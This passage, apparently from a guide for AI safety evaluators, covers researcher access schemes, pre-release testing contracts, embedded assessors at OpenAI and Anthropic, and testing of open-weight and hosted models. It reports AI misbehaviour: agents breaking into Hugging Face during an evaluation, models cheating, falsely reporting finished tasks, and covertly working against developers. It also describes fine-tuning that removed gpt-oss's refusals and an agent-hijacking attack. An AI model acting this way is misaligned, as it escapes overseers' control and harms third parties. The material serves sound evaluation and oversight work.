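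A tester with vetted access can also compare a model with and without some of its safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and the public Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, and that their scores differ because of tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific tasks for agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so the safeguards made little difference there. With Daybreak, the tester can send the same prompt twice through the API, once with standard refusals and once with reduced refusals. She has to set the option explicitly each time, because some older models otherwise use the highest tier her account allows, whereas models from GPT-6.1 Terra onwards use the standard safeguards. An approved tester who overlooks this could publish results obtained with reduced safeguards as if they applied to ordinary users.

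Membership also brings more monitoring. Anthropic requires data retention for most participants, 30 days by default for Mythos models, so it holds a record of what testers tried and found. Access can be withdrawn. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which would have halted any study that depended on either model. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for some US organisations.

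| Scheme | Who can use it | What they get | Permission to attack the model's safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Researchers at universities, research organisations and nonprofits | Up to $1,000 for public models, valid for 12 months | None; the usage policies apply |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Safety and alignment researchers | Usually $1,000 for standard models | None; Anthropic points to an employee's sponsorship or the bug bounty |
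| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Fellows for 2026–27 | Stipend, mentor and credits, but no internal access | None announced |
| Google's Gemini previews | Developers in supported regions | Models before general release, often with tighter limits | None; Google's 2024 terms banned attempts to bypass safety features |
| Daybreak Blue | Verified individuals and organisations | Fewer cyber refusals on some general models | None; the usage policies apply |
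| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Specialised cyber models and fewer refusals on more general models | None; the usage policies apply |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Verified individuals and organisations | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with adjusted cyber safeguards | None; the Usage Policy applies in full |
| Anthropic Red Team and Specialized Access | Vetted organisations | The same models, for riskier security work | None; the Usage Policy applies in full |

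Credit programmes seem uncommon elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *Providing Deep Model Access to Safety Researchers*, a July 2025 comparison of seven developers, found no funding or mentoring for outside safety researchers at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. Google DeepMind supplied many mentors to MATS, a research training programme, but the institute listed no credits from the company. All five companies had published the weights of at least one model, which is more useful than credits for some tests. The comparison is more than a year old and doesn't cover Microsoft, which is involved in the schemes above as a Glasswing partner and as a cloud provider that offers Claude to customers.

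### Why the providers say no, and what researchers object to

Anthropic gives two reasons for keeping non-public models and exemptions out of its credit programme. It could not sustain a free programme with thousands of applicants if each needed individual treatment, and it reserves unreleased models for a very small number of testing partners to protect the safety and integrity of its systems. Anthropic had a more specific concern about Mythos, saying in June 2026 that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release such capabilities to everyone. It later released the Fable models with safeguards meant to make such a release possible.

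There are good reasons to be cautious about granting exemptions. Attackers would want to steal exempt accounts, and many people who claim to be red-teamers would be hard to distinguish from people who only want the forbidden answer.

Researchers object that these arrangements let the company decide who may examine it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* argued in 2024 that researcher programmes can't adequately replace independent access, because they reach too few kinds of researchers, provide too little money and depend on the companies' interests. It also described researchers who feared suspension or legal action for work done in good faith. The current terms don't remove that fear. Anthropic can reject applications for any reason without explaining why, and OpenAI's programme excludes people without an affiliation. Both programmes exclude researchers in countries where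 the company doesn't offer its service.

The vetted schemes have made this gatekeeping more valuable. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Most of the money also goes to defenders. OpenAI has offered $1 billion in credits for cyber defence, according to TechRadar, and its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to register their interest. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. These sums are far larger than the $1,000 for a safety researcher.

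The vetted schemes also weaken the argument from volume. If Anthropic can aim to verify an independent security researcher within two days, it could probably verify an independent safety researcher too. The provider does have to trust a successful red-teamer with a working method for defeating its safeguards, whereas a successful defender ends up with repaired software. That difference would justify strict conditions on how the red-teamer stores and reports her findings, but it doesn't seem to justify giving her no application route except a bounty or a friend at the company.

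A researcher whose account OpenAI suspends by mistake can appeal only after losing access. If she was studying a preview that OpenAI can withdraw on two weeks' notice, the model may be gone before she gets an answer.

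## Negotiating access to unreleased models

A tester who wants to examine a model before its release, or without its safeguards, has to negotiate with the company that trained it. The company decides what she sees, binds her to confidentiality and usually reviews her report before she publishes it. Some of these terms are now public, so before she signs, she can find out what other testers accepted.

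### What pre-release testers receive

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work the company gives to outsiders. One is independent evaluation, in which an outside team applies its own methods to a question such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave these teams early checkpoints and some of its own test results. Teams working on cybersecurity and biology tested the model with and without its safeguards, and several others could read its reasoning traces.

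OpenAI also provided zero data retention "where needed", meaning it kept no copy of the tester's prompts or the model's answers. This suits testers with sensitive questions, such as a team with an unpublished exam on handling viruses. However, the testers' own logs are then the only record, so OpenAI has nothing to check if there is a later dispute about what the model did.

Early checkpoints give testers more time, but the company may keep training the model afterwards, so the results may not hold for the released version. It therefore makes sense to ask for the final launch candidates as well. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI stated that outside assessors of its o3 model received both.

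In a methodology review, outsiders check the company's experiments without repeating them. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them to be as dangerous as it could make them, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Few outside organisations have the equipment for this, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and records of the model's attempts with reviewers. It changed the fine-tuning in response to some of their suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting others. Reviewers can spot badly designed experiments this way, but they can't learn how the model would behave in experiments that nobody ran.

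OpenAI also asks specialists to try a model on problems from their own field. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, biologists and other experts worked through their own scenarios with a helpful-only model and scored how much it would help a novice compared with an expert. This method is quick and draws on knowledge that a fixed set of questions misses. But the scores are experts' guesses about novices, who may get stuck at steps an expert no longer notices.

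By default, OpenAI gives outsiders the version of a model it intends to release. It provides a helpful-only model or non-public information only when the evaluation requires it, so a tester should explain in her proposal which claim she could not support without that access.

### What the contracts mean for an unwelcome finding

OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with pre-deployment testers. A tester might find that an early checkpoint often tells users it has finished a task when it has not.

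She may use her work for non-commercial research and academic publication, but only if it reveals no confidential information and OpenAI approves it in writing beforehand. OpenAI describes this review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause doesn't restrict the grounds for refusal. It also sets no deadline for an answer, so OpenAI could delay her paper without ever rejecting it.

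The definition of confidential information weakens her position. It covers the outputs of non-public models and anything she created or discovered by using them, so her transcripts of the false reports are confidential. Whether a model counts as public depends on its status on the date she proposes to publish, so her results may stop being confidential if the model is released by then. But the definition treats each version and snapshot as a separate model, so her evidence stays confidential if OpenAI never releases the checkpoint she tested. Repeating the important tests on the launch candidate would give her a finding about the version that the public receives.

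The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so readers of the researcher's report might never learn that the contract ruled out an obvious experiment.

Some exceptions to confidentiality help the tester. One excerpt lifts confidentiality two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, although few people may still be using the model by then. It also exempts research results from a generally available version. Another exception covers information that people with no access to the confidential material develop independently. So a colleague who has never seen the checkpoint could run a similar test on the released model and publish it, as long as the tester gives him no confidential information. The agreement also allows disclosures that a law or court requires, provided that she tries to limit them.

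These excerpts are illustrative and seem to come from more than one agreement. One exempts results from the public version, while another requires approval before the tester publishes any of her work, so she needs to know which wording is in her own contract.

OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors compensation, as money, API credits or both, though some organisations decline it. Payment doesn't depend on the results. However, the policy doesn't guarantee further contracts, so an organisation that gets most of its work from one developer has a reason to phrase its findings gently.

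It is hard to tell how often these powers have suppressed anything, because outsiders can't count the reports that testers never submitted or that OpenAI never approved. OpenAI has approved at least some unflattering results, including the account of frequent cheating in METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The government route

Government institutes negotiate separately. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its voluntary agreements with UK AISI and with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tests models for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. By May 2026 it had agreements with five AI laboratories and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

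The institutes also test finished products. In July 2025, CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and used that access to learn how the system was built. It then attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. A skilled attacker could have used them to control the computers the agent was using in that session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

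CAISI initially thought the two flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections in the product blocked them. After further analysis, it combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the sequence succeeded about half the time. A team with only a few days might well have reported the two flaws as harmless. Early access was useful here mainly because it prepared CAISI for the later test of the system that customers had.

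OpenAI has tested its safeguards against biological misuse with UK AISI and CAISI. Companies still give these government teams access voluntarily, and the access can run into ordinary problems, as UK AISI found with GPT-5.5. Private testers can't get access this way, but they can cite it as a precedent, because a company that has already given a government team a version with fewer safeguards has worked out how to do so securely.

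### Evaluators inside the company

Testing a model only just before release misses whatever happened earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before anyone outside sees it. Many risks also depend on the company's own practices, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere it runs, and testers can't examine those practices by sending prompts.

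In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised such evaluators "employee-like access" to its systems. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models.

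| Assessor | Staff | Duration | Access | Pay | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six | Four months | Selected models and checkpoints, with relevant code, training data and monitoring systems; approved employees | Not confirmed | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Number not confirmed; OpenAI approves each person | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, raw reasoning traces, selected internal evaluations and past transcripts | None; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Transluce controls the text, subject to redactions; no results on internal-only models |
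| METR at OpenAI | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers; number not confirmed | Not confirmed | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Not confirmed | Findings as the work progresses, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
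| METR at Anthropic | Six | Not confirmed | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Not confirmed | Anthropic has no veto, but can require narrow redactions |

The two OpenAI pilots with a stated length are both longer than the maximum of 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues found elsewhere. Transluce's six-week pilot spans about 30 weekdays, some of them holidays.

Apollo Research will investigate whether models covertly work against their developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims it will assess: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests don't trigger it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this design, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety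 claims. Both sides then know what evidence the evaluator needs. However, problems outside the agreed claims may get no attention.

Apollo can query intermediate checkpoints and examine training runs, including the rewards the model received, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible or would create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold or redact material merely because it looks bad.

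Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, for example, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitor's records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is much better than silence, but readers may still not know how serious the missing information is.

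Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists at least one internal-only model among those Transluce may use, but the agreement bars it from publishing results about such models. If Transluce found that one of OpenAI's tests missed deception in an internal model, it could look for the same failure in a released model and publish that result, but it could not publish a failure that occurred only in the internal model. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members have authority over the company.

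METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards for its attempts. METR chooses what to investigate within that run, which gives it more freedom than a list of agreed claims would. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on a further test of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

Goodfire's role is the least independent of the four. The company will help OpenAI's researchers monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. This work may well make the models safer, but readers who want an outside judgement of OpenAI will probably learn more from the other three assessors.

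### How Anthropic's arrangement differs

METR got broader terms from Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's six staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models are off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents or practices. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

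Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Apollo has to work from OpenAI's list of approved employees, though it can suggest additions. An employee who knows about a problem may not be on that list, and Apollo may not know enough to suggest adding her.

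Few evaluators get METR's terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact their reports. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report under the lowest tier's terms. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review, so a tester who accepts the lowest tier should ask what would qualify her for a higher one.

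The negotiations are encouraging for other testers. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR published a proposal for private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about limits on access. Organisations with METR's reputation can bargain this way, but a small team probably has to reuse the terms METR obtained.

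### Whether this is "employee-like access"

Critics say that OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which an employee with a serious concern might not want.

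Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the main criticism doesn't depend on the magazine's word, since Transluce itself states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

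OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list, and they have a way to get official statements about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access is deep and covers the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review.

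This is a fair defence of the programme as a pilot, and Transluce expects a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027. But the defence doesn't answer the complaint about the promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge and worries that the company is retreating from it, though he welcomes the pilots and the choice of assessors.

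OpenAI's right to approve Transluce's staff is a mild restriction if OpenAI screens only for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, as the agreement provides. Control over which employees an assessor may question is more serious because it can directly affect the findings.

More access would also help little without enough people to review the evidence. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, as Mother Jones reports.

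The assessors' best protection is the right to describe the limits they worked under. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. Transluce will report which access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. Such disclosure improves on the terms in the older contract excerpts, which made the agreement itself confidential. It lets readers discount a reassuring conclusion based on a small part of the record, though it doesn't recover the missing evidence.

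### The EU Code of Practice and AEF-1

Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have made broader commitments to outside evaluators. The Code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The Code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

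Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test such a model. A company may do without the independent evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Under the Code, companies should give evaluation teams the access their tests require, which can include activations, gradients, reasoning traces and the model version with the fewest safeguards. Teams should also have enough time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations. This is not a fixed minimum, and words such as "adequate" leave companies considerable discretion. Still, if a signatory offers a tester one week, she can cite the figure and ask why her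 test needs so much less time.

The Code is stricter about models already on the market. Signatories agree to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version, its reasoning traces and a version with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to train on the evaluators' prompts without permission and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. They may not delay publication for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would materially increase the risk.

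The tester with the untruthful checkpoint can't rely on that deadline, because it applies only to released models. She can ask the company to write the same 30 days into her contract. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. That delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use, as long as it is limited.

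The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. It can't force a company to agree to anything, but testers can use it as a published baseline in negotiations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. If Apollo and METR documented their conditions the same way, readers could compare what OpenAI allowed each of them without having to reconcile differently worded announcements.

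### Terms to settle before starting

A tester can draw on all these arrangements when she negotiates her own. She should get the following in writing before she receives access:

- Version: which checkpoint she will test, whether it is a launch candidate, and whether the company will tell her when it changes. She should also ask for time to repeat the main tests on the version that goes on sale.
- Safeguards: which filters, monitors and refusals are active, and whether her account is exempt from any of them. If she needs results with and without safeguards, the agreement should name both configurations.
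- Time: a number of business days that starts when the access works, rather than when the company sends the login details. Lost days should extend the test.
- Logs: who keeps the prompts, answers and reasoning traces, for how long, and whether the company may read them or train on them. If she chooses zero data retention, she needs permission to keep her own copies.
- Staff: the grounds on which the company may reject members of her team, which employees she may question, and whether she can speak to them privately. She also needs to know what she may publish from those conversations.
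- Publication: a deadline for the company's review and a closed list of reasons for redaction. The contract should let her describe her conditions of access, and it should state what happens to findings about a checkpoint that the company never releases.
- Disputes: who decides when she and her contact at the company disagree. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or raise it with the committee directly. A small team may not get that, but it can ask for a named senior person who doesn't run the project under test.
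- Incidents: whom she must call, and how quickly, if the model reaches a system outside the test or she discovers an urgent danger. The contract should also let her warn the people affected. Under OpenAI's published definition, the outputs of an unreleased model are confidential, so a tester who tells a website's owner that the model has broken into his server could be breaching her agreement.

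## Testing local copies and frozen versions

A tester can avoid these negotiations if the developer has published a model's weights. She can download the files and run the model on her own machines without seeking approval for each experiment. In August 2025, OpenAI released two text-only models this way, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they come under the Apache 2.0 licence and a separate usage policy.

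### What changes when the tester holds the weights

Nobody else uses the tester's copy, so her attacks can't slow down other customers or reach them through shared memory or feedback. OpenAI doesn't see her prompts and can't suspend her in the middle of a study, but it also can't warn her about a reckless experiment.

She also controls every setting, while hosted services have been removing some controls. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature, which sets how random the choice of words is, among the settings removed from the October 2026 version of the company's API. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. It stopped admitting new customers in May 2026, and existing ones can't start new training jobs after 6 January 2027. On a local copy, she can set the temperature, fix the random seed and repeat a run hundreds of times without paying for each token.

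Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. gpt-oss has three levels of reasoning effort, which the user sets in the system prompt. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, without tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% at the low level and 92.5% at the high one, so a tester who used only the low level would badly underestimate the model.

Because she holds the weights, she can also inspect and retrain the model as freely as she could at AL3, the highest access level in Charnock and colleagues' scheme, but she doesn't get the information that comes with that level.

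Running gpt-oss takes fairly modest hardware. The larger model is a 60.8 GiB download and fits on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The smaller one runs on machines with as little as 16 GB. Retraining either model takes much more memory and expertise than running it.

The software is easier to get wrong. Conversations with gpt-oss must follow a particular format, with markers for who is speaking and separate channels for reasoning, tool use and the final answer. In a longer conversation, the harness should delete the reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI says that using the format correctly is critical to getting the model's best performance, so a low score may only be due to a bug in the tester's harness. Before testing anything new, it is sensible to reproduce one of OpenAI's published scores.

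A local model can still affect other people if it has tools. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to browse the web and run code, so an agent built on it needs the same containment as one built on a hosted model.

A local test also leaves out most of the product. OpenAI warns that developers may have to add their own safeguards to match the protections around its hosted models.

### Testing the worst version of an open model

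Testing an open model as released can give false reassurance, because anyone can retrain it. On one set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe their pre-release attempt at OpenAI to make the model as dangerous as possible.

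The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget of several million dollars. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further. Playing this role, the researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, with little effect on the model's general abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking.

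OpenAI compared gpt-oss's results with those of o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology, High means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three open models, because the extra harm from a release depends partly on what attackers can already download. Once people have a model's weights, OpenAI can't withdraw or repair them.

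The retraining made a clear difference in biology. The model scored above the expert baseline on the questions it had previously refused, but did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and scored lower on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by a small margin.

The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time poorly and giving up on promising approaches too soon. Neither version completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints, and neither did o3.

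Repeated attempts could make up for some of this weakness. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges if given 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws can make that many attempts, but that many on a live system would probably attract attention.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available, without significantly advancing them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group agreed that the retrained models stayed below High, and OpenAI published the weights.

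The researchers didn't retrain the other open models, so they probably underestimated them and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. That errs on the side of caution, but they may also have underestimated gpt-oss itself, since their training data was fairly small and their harness simple. They acknowledge both limits and warn against judging each release only by how much it adds, because a series of small steps could eventually take open models past a dangerous level.

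### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI had three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang) examine this method rather than repeat the training themselves. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. For example, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting based on procedures not available online, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

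METR (2025) describes how narrow the review was. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The transcripts METR first received came from a retrained version of o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, rather than from gpt-oss.

METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI didn't disclose its thresholds for High biological capability or explain how it had chosen them. OpenAI told METR only that it had set them internally in advance. METR could assess how OpenAI measured the model but didn't know what score would have stopped the release. OpenAI also reviewed METR's account before publication and had METR remove a reference to an early draft of the paper. METR reports that its conclusions didn't change.

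In addition to the outside review, SecureBio, another outside group, tested the retrained biology model. It found that the model generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a leading open model at the time, but was less reliable than o3.

Other researchers can now repeat the experiment on gpt-oss if they can afford it. The comparison with o3 will be harder to repeat, because OpenAI scheduled that model to shut down on 11 December 2026.

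### Checking what a host is really serving

Some open models are too large for most testers to run. Most people who use Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, pay a company to host it. The host may compress the weights to save money, watermark the output or set up the software incorrectly, and its customers may never find out.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check. The tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the host and to a trusted copy of the weights. She collects about ten answers per prompt from each. Since the answers vary at random, she can't just look for identical ones, so she compares the two collections statistically:

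1. She measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character.
2. She averages this similarity over pairs of trusted answers (call the average T), over pairs of the host's answers (H), and over mixed pairs with one answer from each (M).
3. She calculates the distance T + H − 2M. If both collections come from the same model, mixed pairs should be about as similar as the others, so the distance should be close to zero.
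4. She repeats the calculation with pairs of collections that both come from the trusted copy, to see how large the distance gets by chance. If the host's distance is larger than nearly all of these, she concludes that it is serving something different.

Suppose that on average 30% of characters match in trusted pairs, 34% in the host's pairs and 29% in mixed pairs. The distance is then 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.29, or 0.06. Whether 0.06 is suspicious depends on how much the trusted copy varies by itself.

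In simulations that compared tokens, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models, with the false alarm rate set at 5%. The test was weaker when it compared characters, which testers usually have to use because many hosts return only finished text. It almost always detected when one model had replaced another, except between some closely related Llama models, where it succeeded about three-quarters of the time.

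Gao and colleagues then tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models, from nine companies, in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. An audit cost less than a dollar in hosting fees, but the tester also needs trusted answers to compare against. For a very large model, she could collect them by renting hardware for a day. The researchers disclosed in the paper that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test, and said they shared no results with any host before publication.

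The choice of prompts affects the result. Fireworks AI's version of Llama 3.1 8B passed when the prompts were Wikipedia passages to continue but failed when they were programming tasks or general instructions. A safety tester should therefore include prompts like those in her study, because harmless passages probably won't reveal a filter that acts only on dangerous requests.

A failed check doesn't prove that the host cheated or that its version is less safe. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between a model's distance from the reference and the change in its programming score. Fireworks had also disclosed that it reused stored answers to save computation, which changes the range of answers customers receive.

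*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three unofficial services that claim to sell access to well-known models, comparing their answers with the official service's. One service's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave detectably different answers to mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, a pass covers only the sampled prompts and doesn't certify that a service is honest.

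### Frozen versions of closed models

Most closed models are available only from the provider or its partners, so the nearest thing to a local copy is a dated snapshot such as *gpt-5-2025-08-07*. However, testers can't inspect the model file to confirm that it hasn't changed. In *Model comparison pages*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the company's promise that behaviour will "remain consistent" and calls it untrue, alleging nearly two years of unannounced changes to versioned models. The allegation is anecdotal, but a tester can check for changes by saving answers to a fixed set of prompts on the first day and comparing them with later answers using Gao and colleagues' test.

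Even if the weights stay the same, the provider can change the filters, the serving software or the hidden instructions around them. Another forum post, *Feature Request*, asks for a dated version of a GPT-5 chat model for reproducible research. It says OpenAI could keep its hidden instructions secret, as long as the model's behaviour didn't change after researchers had published results.

A test can become unrepeatable even if the model doesn't change. Since Anthropic removed the temperature setting, a script that set it on an older Claude snapshot gets an error if it uses the newest version of the API. The tester can specify an earlier API version, but that doesn't help with Claude 4.7 and later models, which reject any temperature other than the default.

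A model name without a date gives less assurance that the model will stay the same. In January 2026, OpenAI changed the standing instructions for GPT-5.2 Instant to make it more conversational but kept the name. In May, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API, again without renaming it. OpenAI's *Changelog* says that *chat-latest* points to the newest model available to ChatGPT's paying customers and that the company will update it regularly.

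A tester may have to choose between a version that doesn't change and the version people use. A dated snapshot is better for testing whether a new prompt makes an attack work more often. If she wants to know what ChatGPT's customers might encounter this week, *chat-latest* is the better choice, as long as she finishes quickly and records the date.

### Retirement dates

Providers also shut down snapshots. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timetable. But on 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on 14 January 2027, only three months later, although both appear to be generally available models. Some customers may be able to keep using a snapshot after its shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity.

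Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. It scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November 2026, 14 months after the date in the model's name. A study can take that long to go from first experiment to published paper, and by then nobody can check the result on the original model through Anthropic. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate, so a model may stay available longer on one of their services.

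Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires models, researchers lose access they need for ongoing and comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make past models public again someday. In the meantime, it sometimes grants API access to certain retired models. Researchers apply through a form separate from the External Researcher Access Program and pay standard prices. Anthropic describes these grants as special cases, so planning a long study around getting approval would be risky.

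Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes it as the first model to go through the company's full retirement process, in January 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that Anthropic normally keeps retired models only for itself, but that all paying customers can still use Claude Opus 3.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

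Much of the concern about changing models goes back to *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks, including mathematics, programming, medical exam questions and sensitive requests. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, which is close to guessing. GPT-3.5 improved considerably on the same task.

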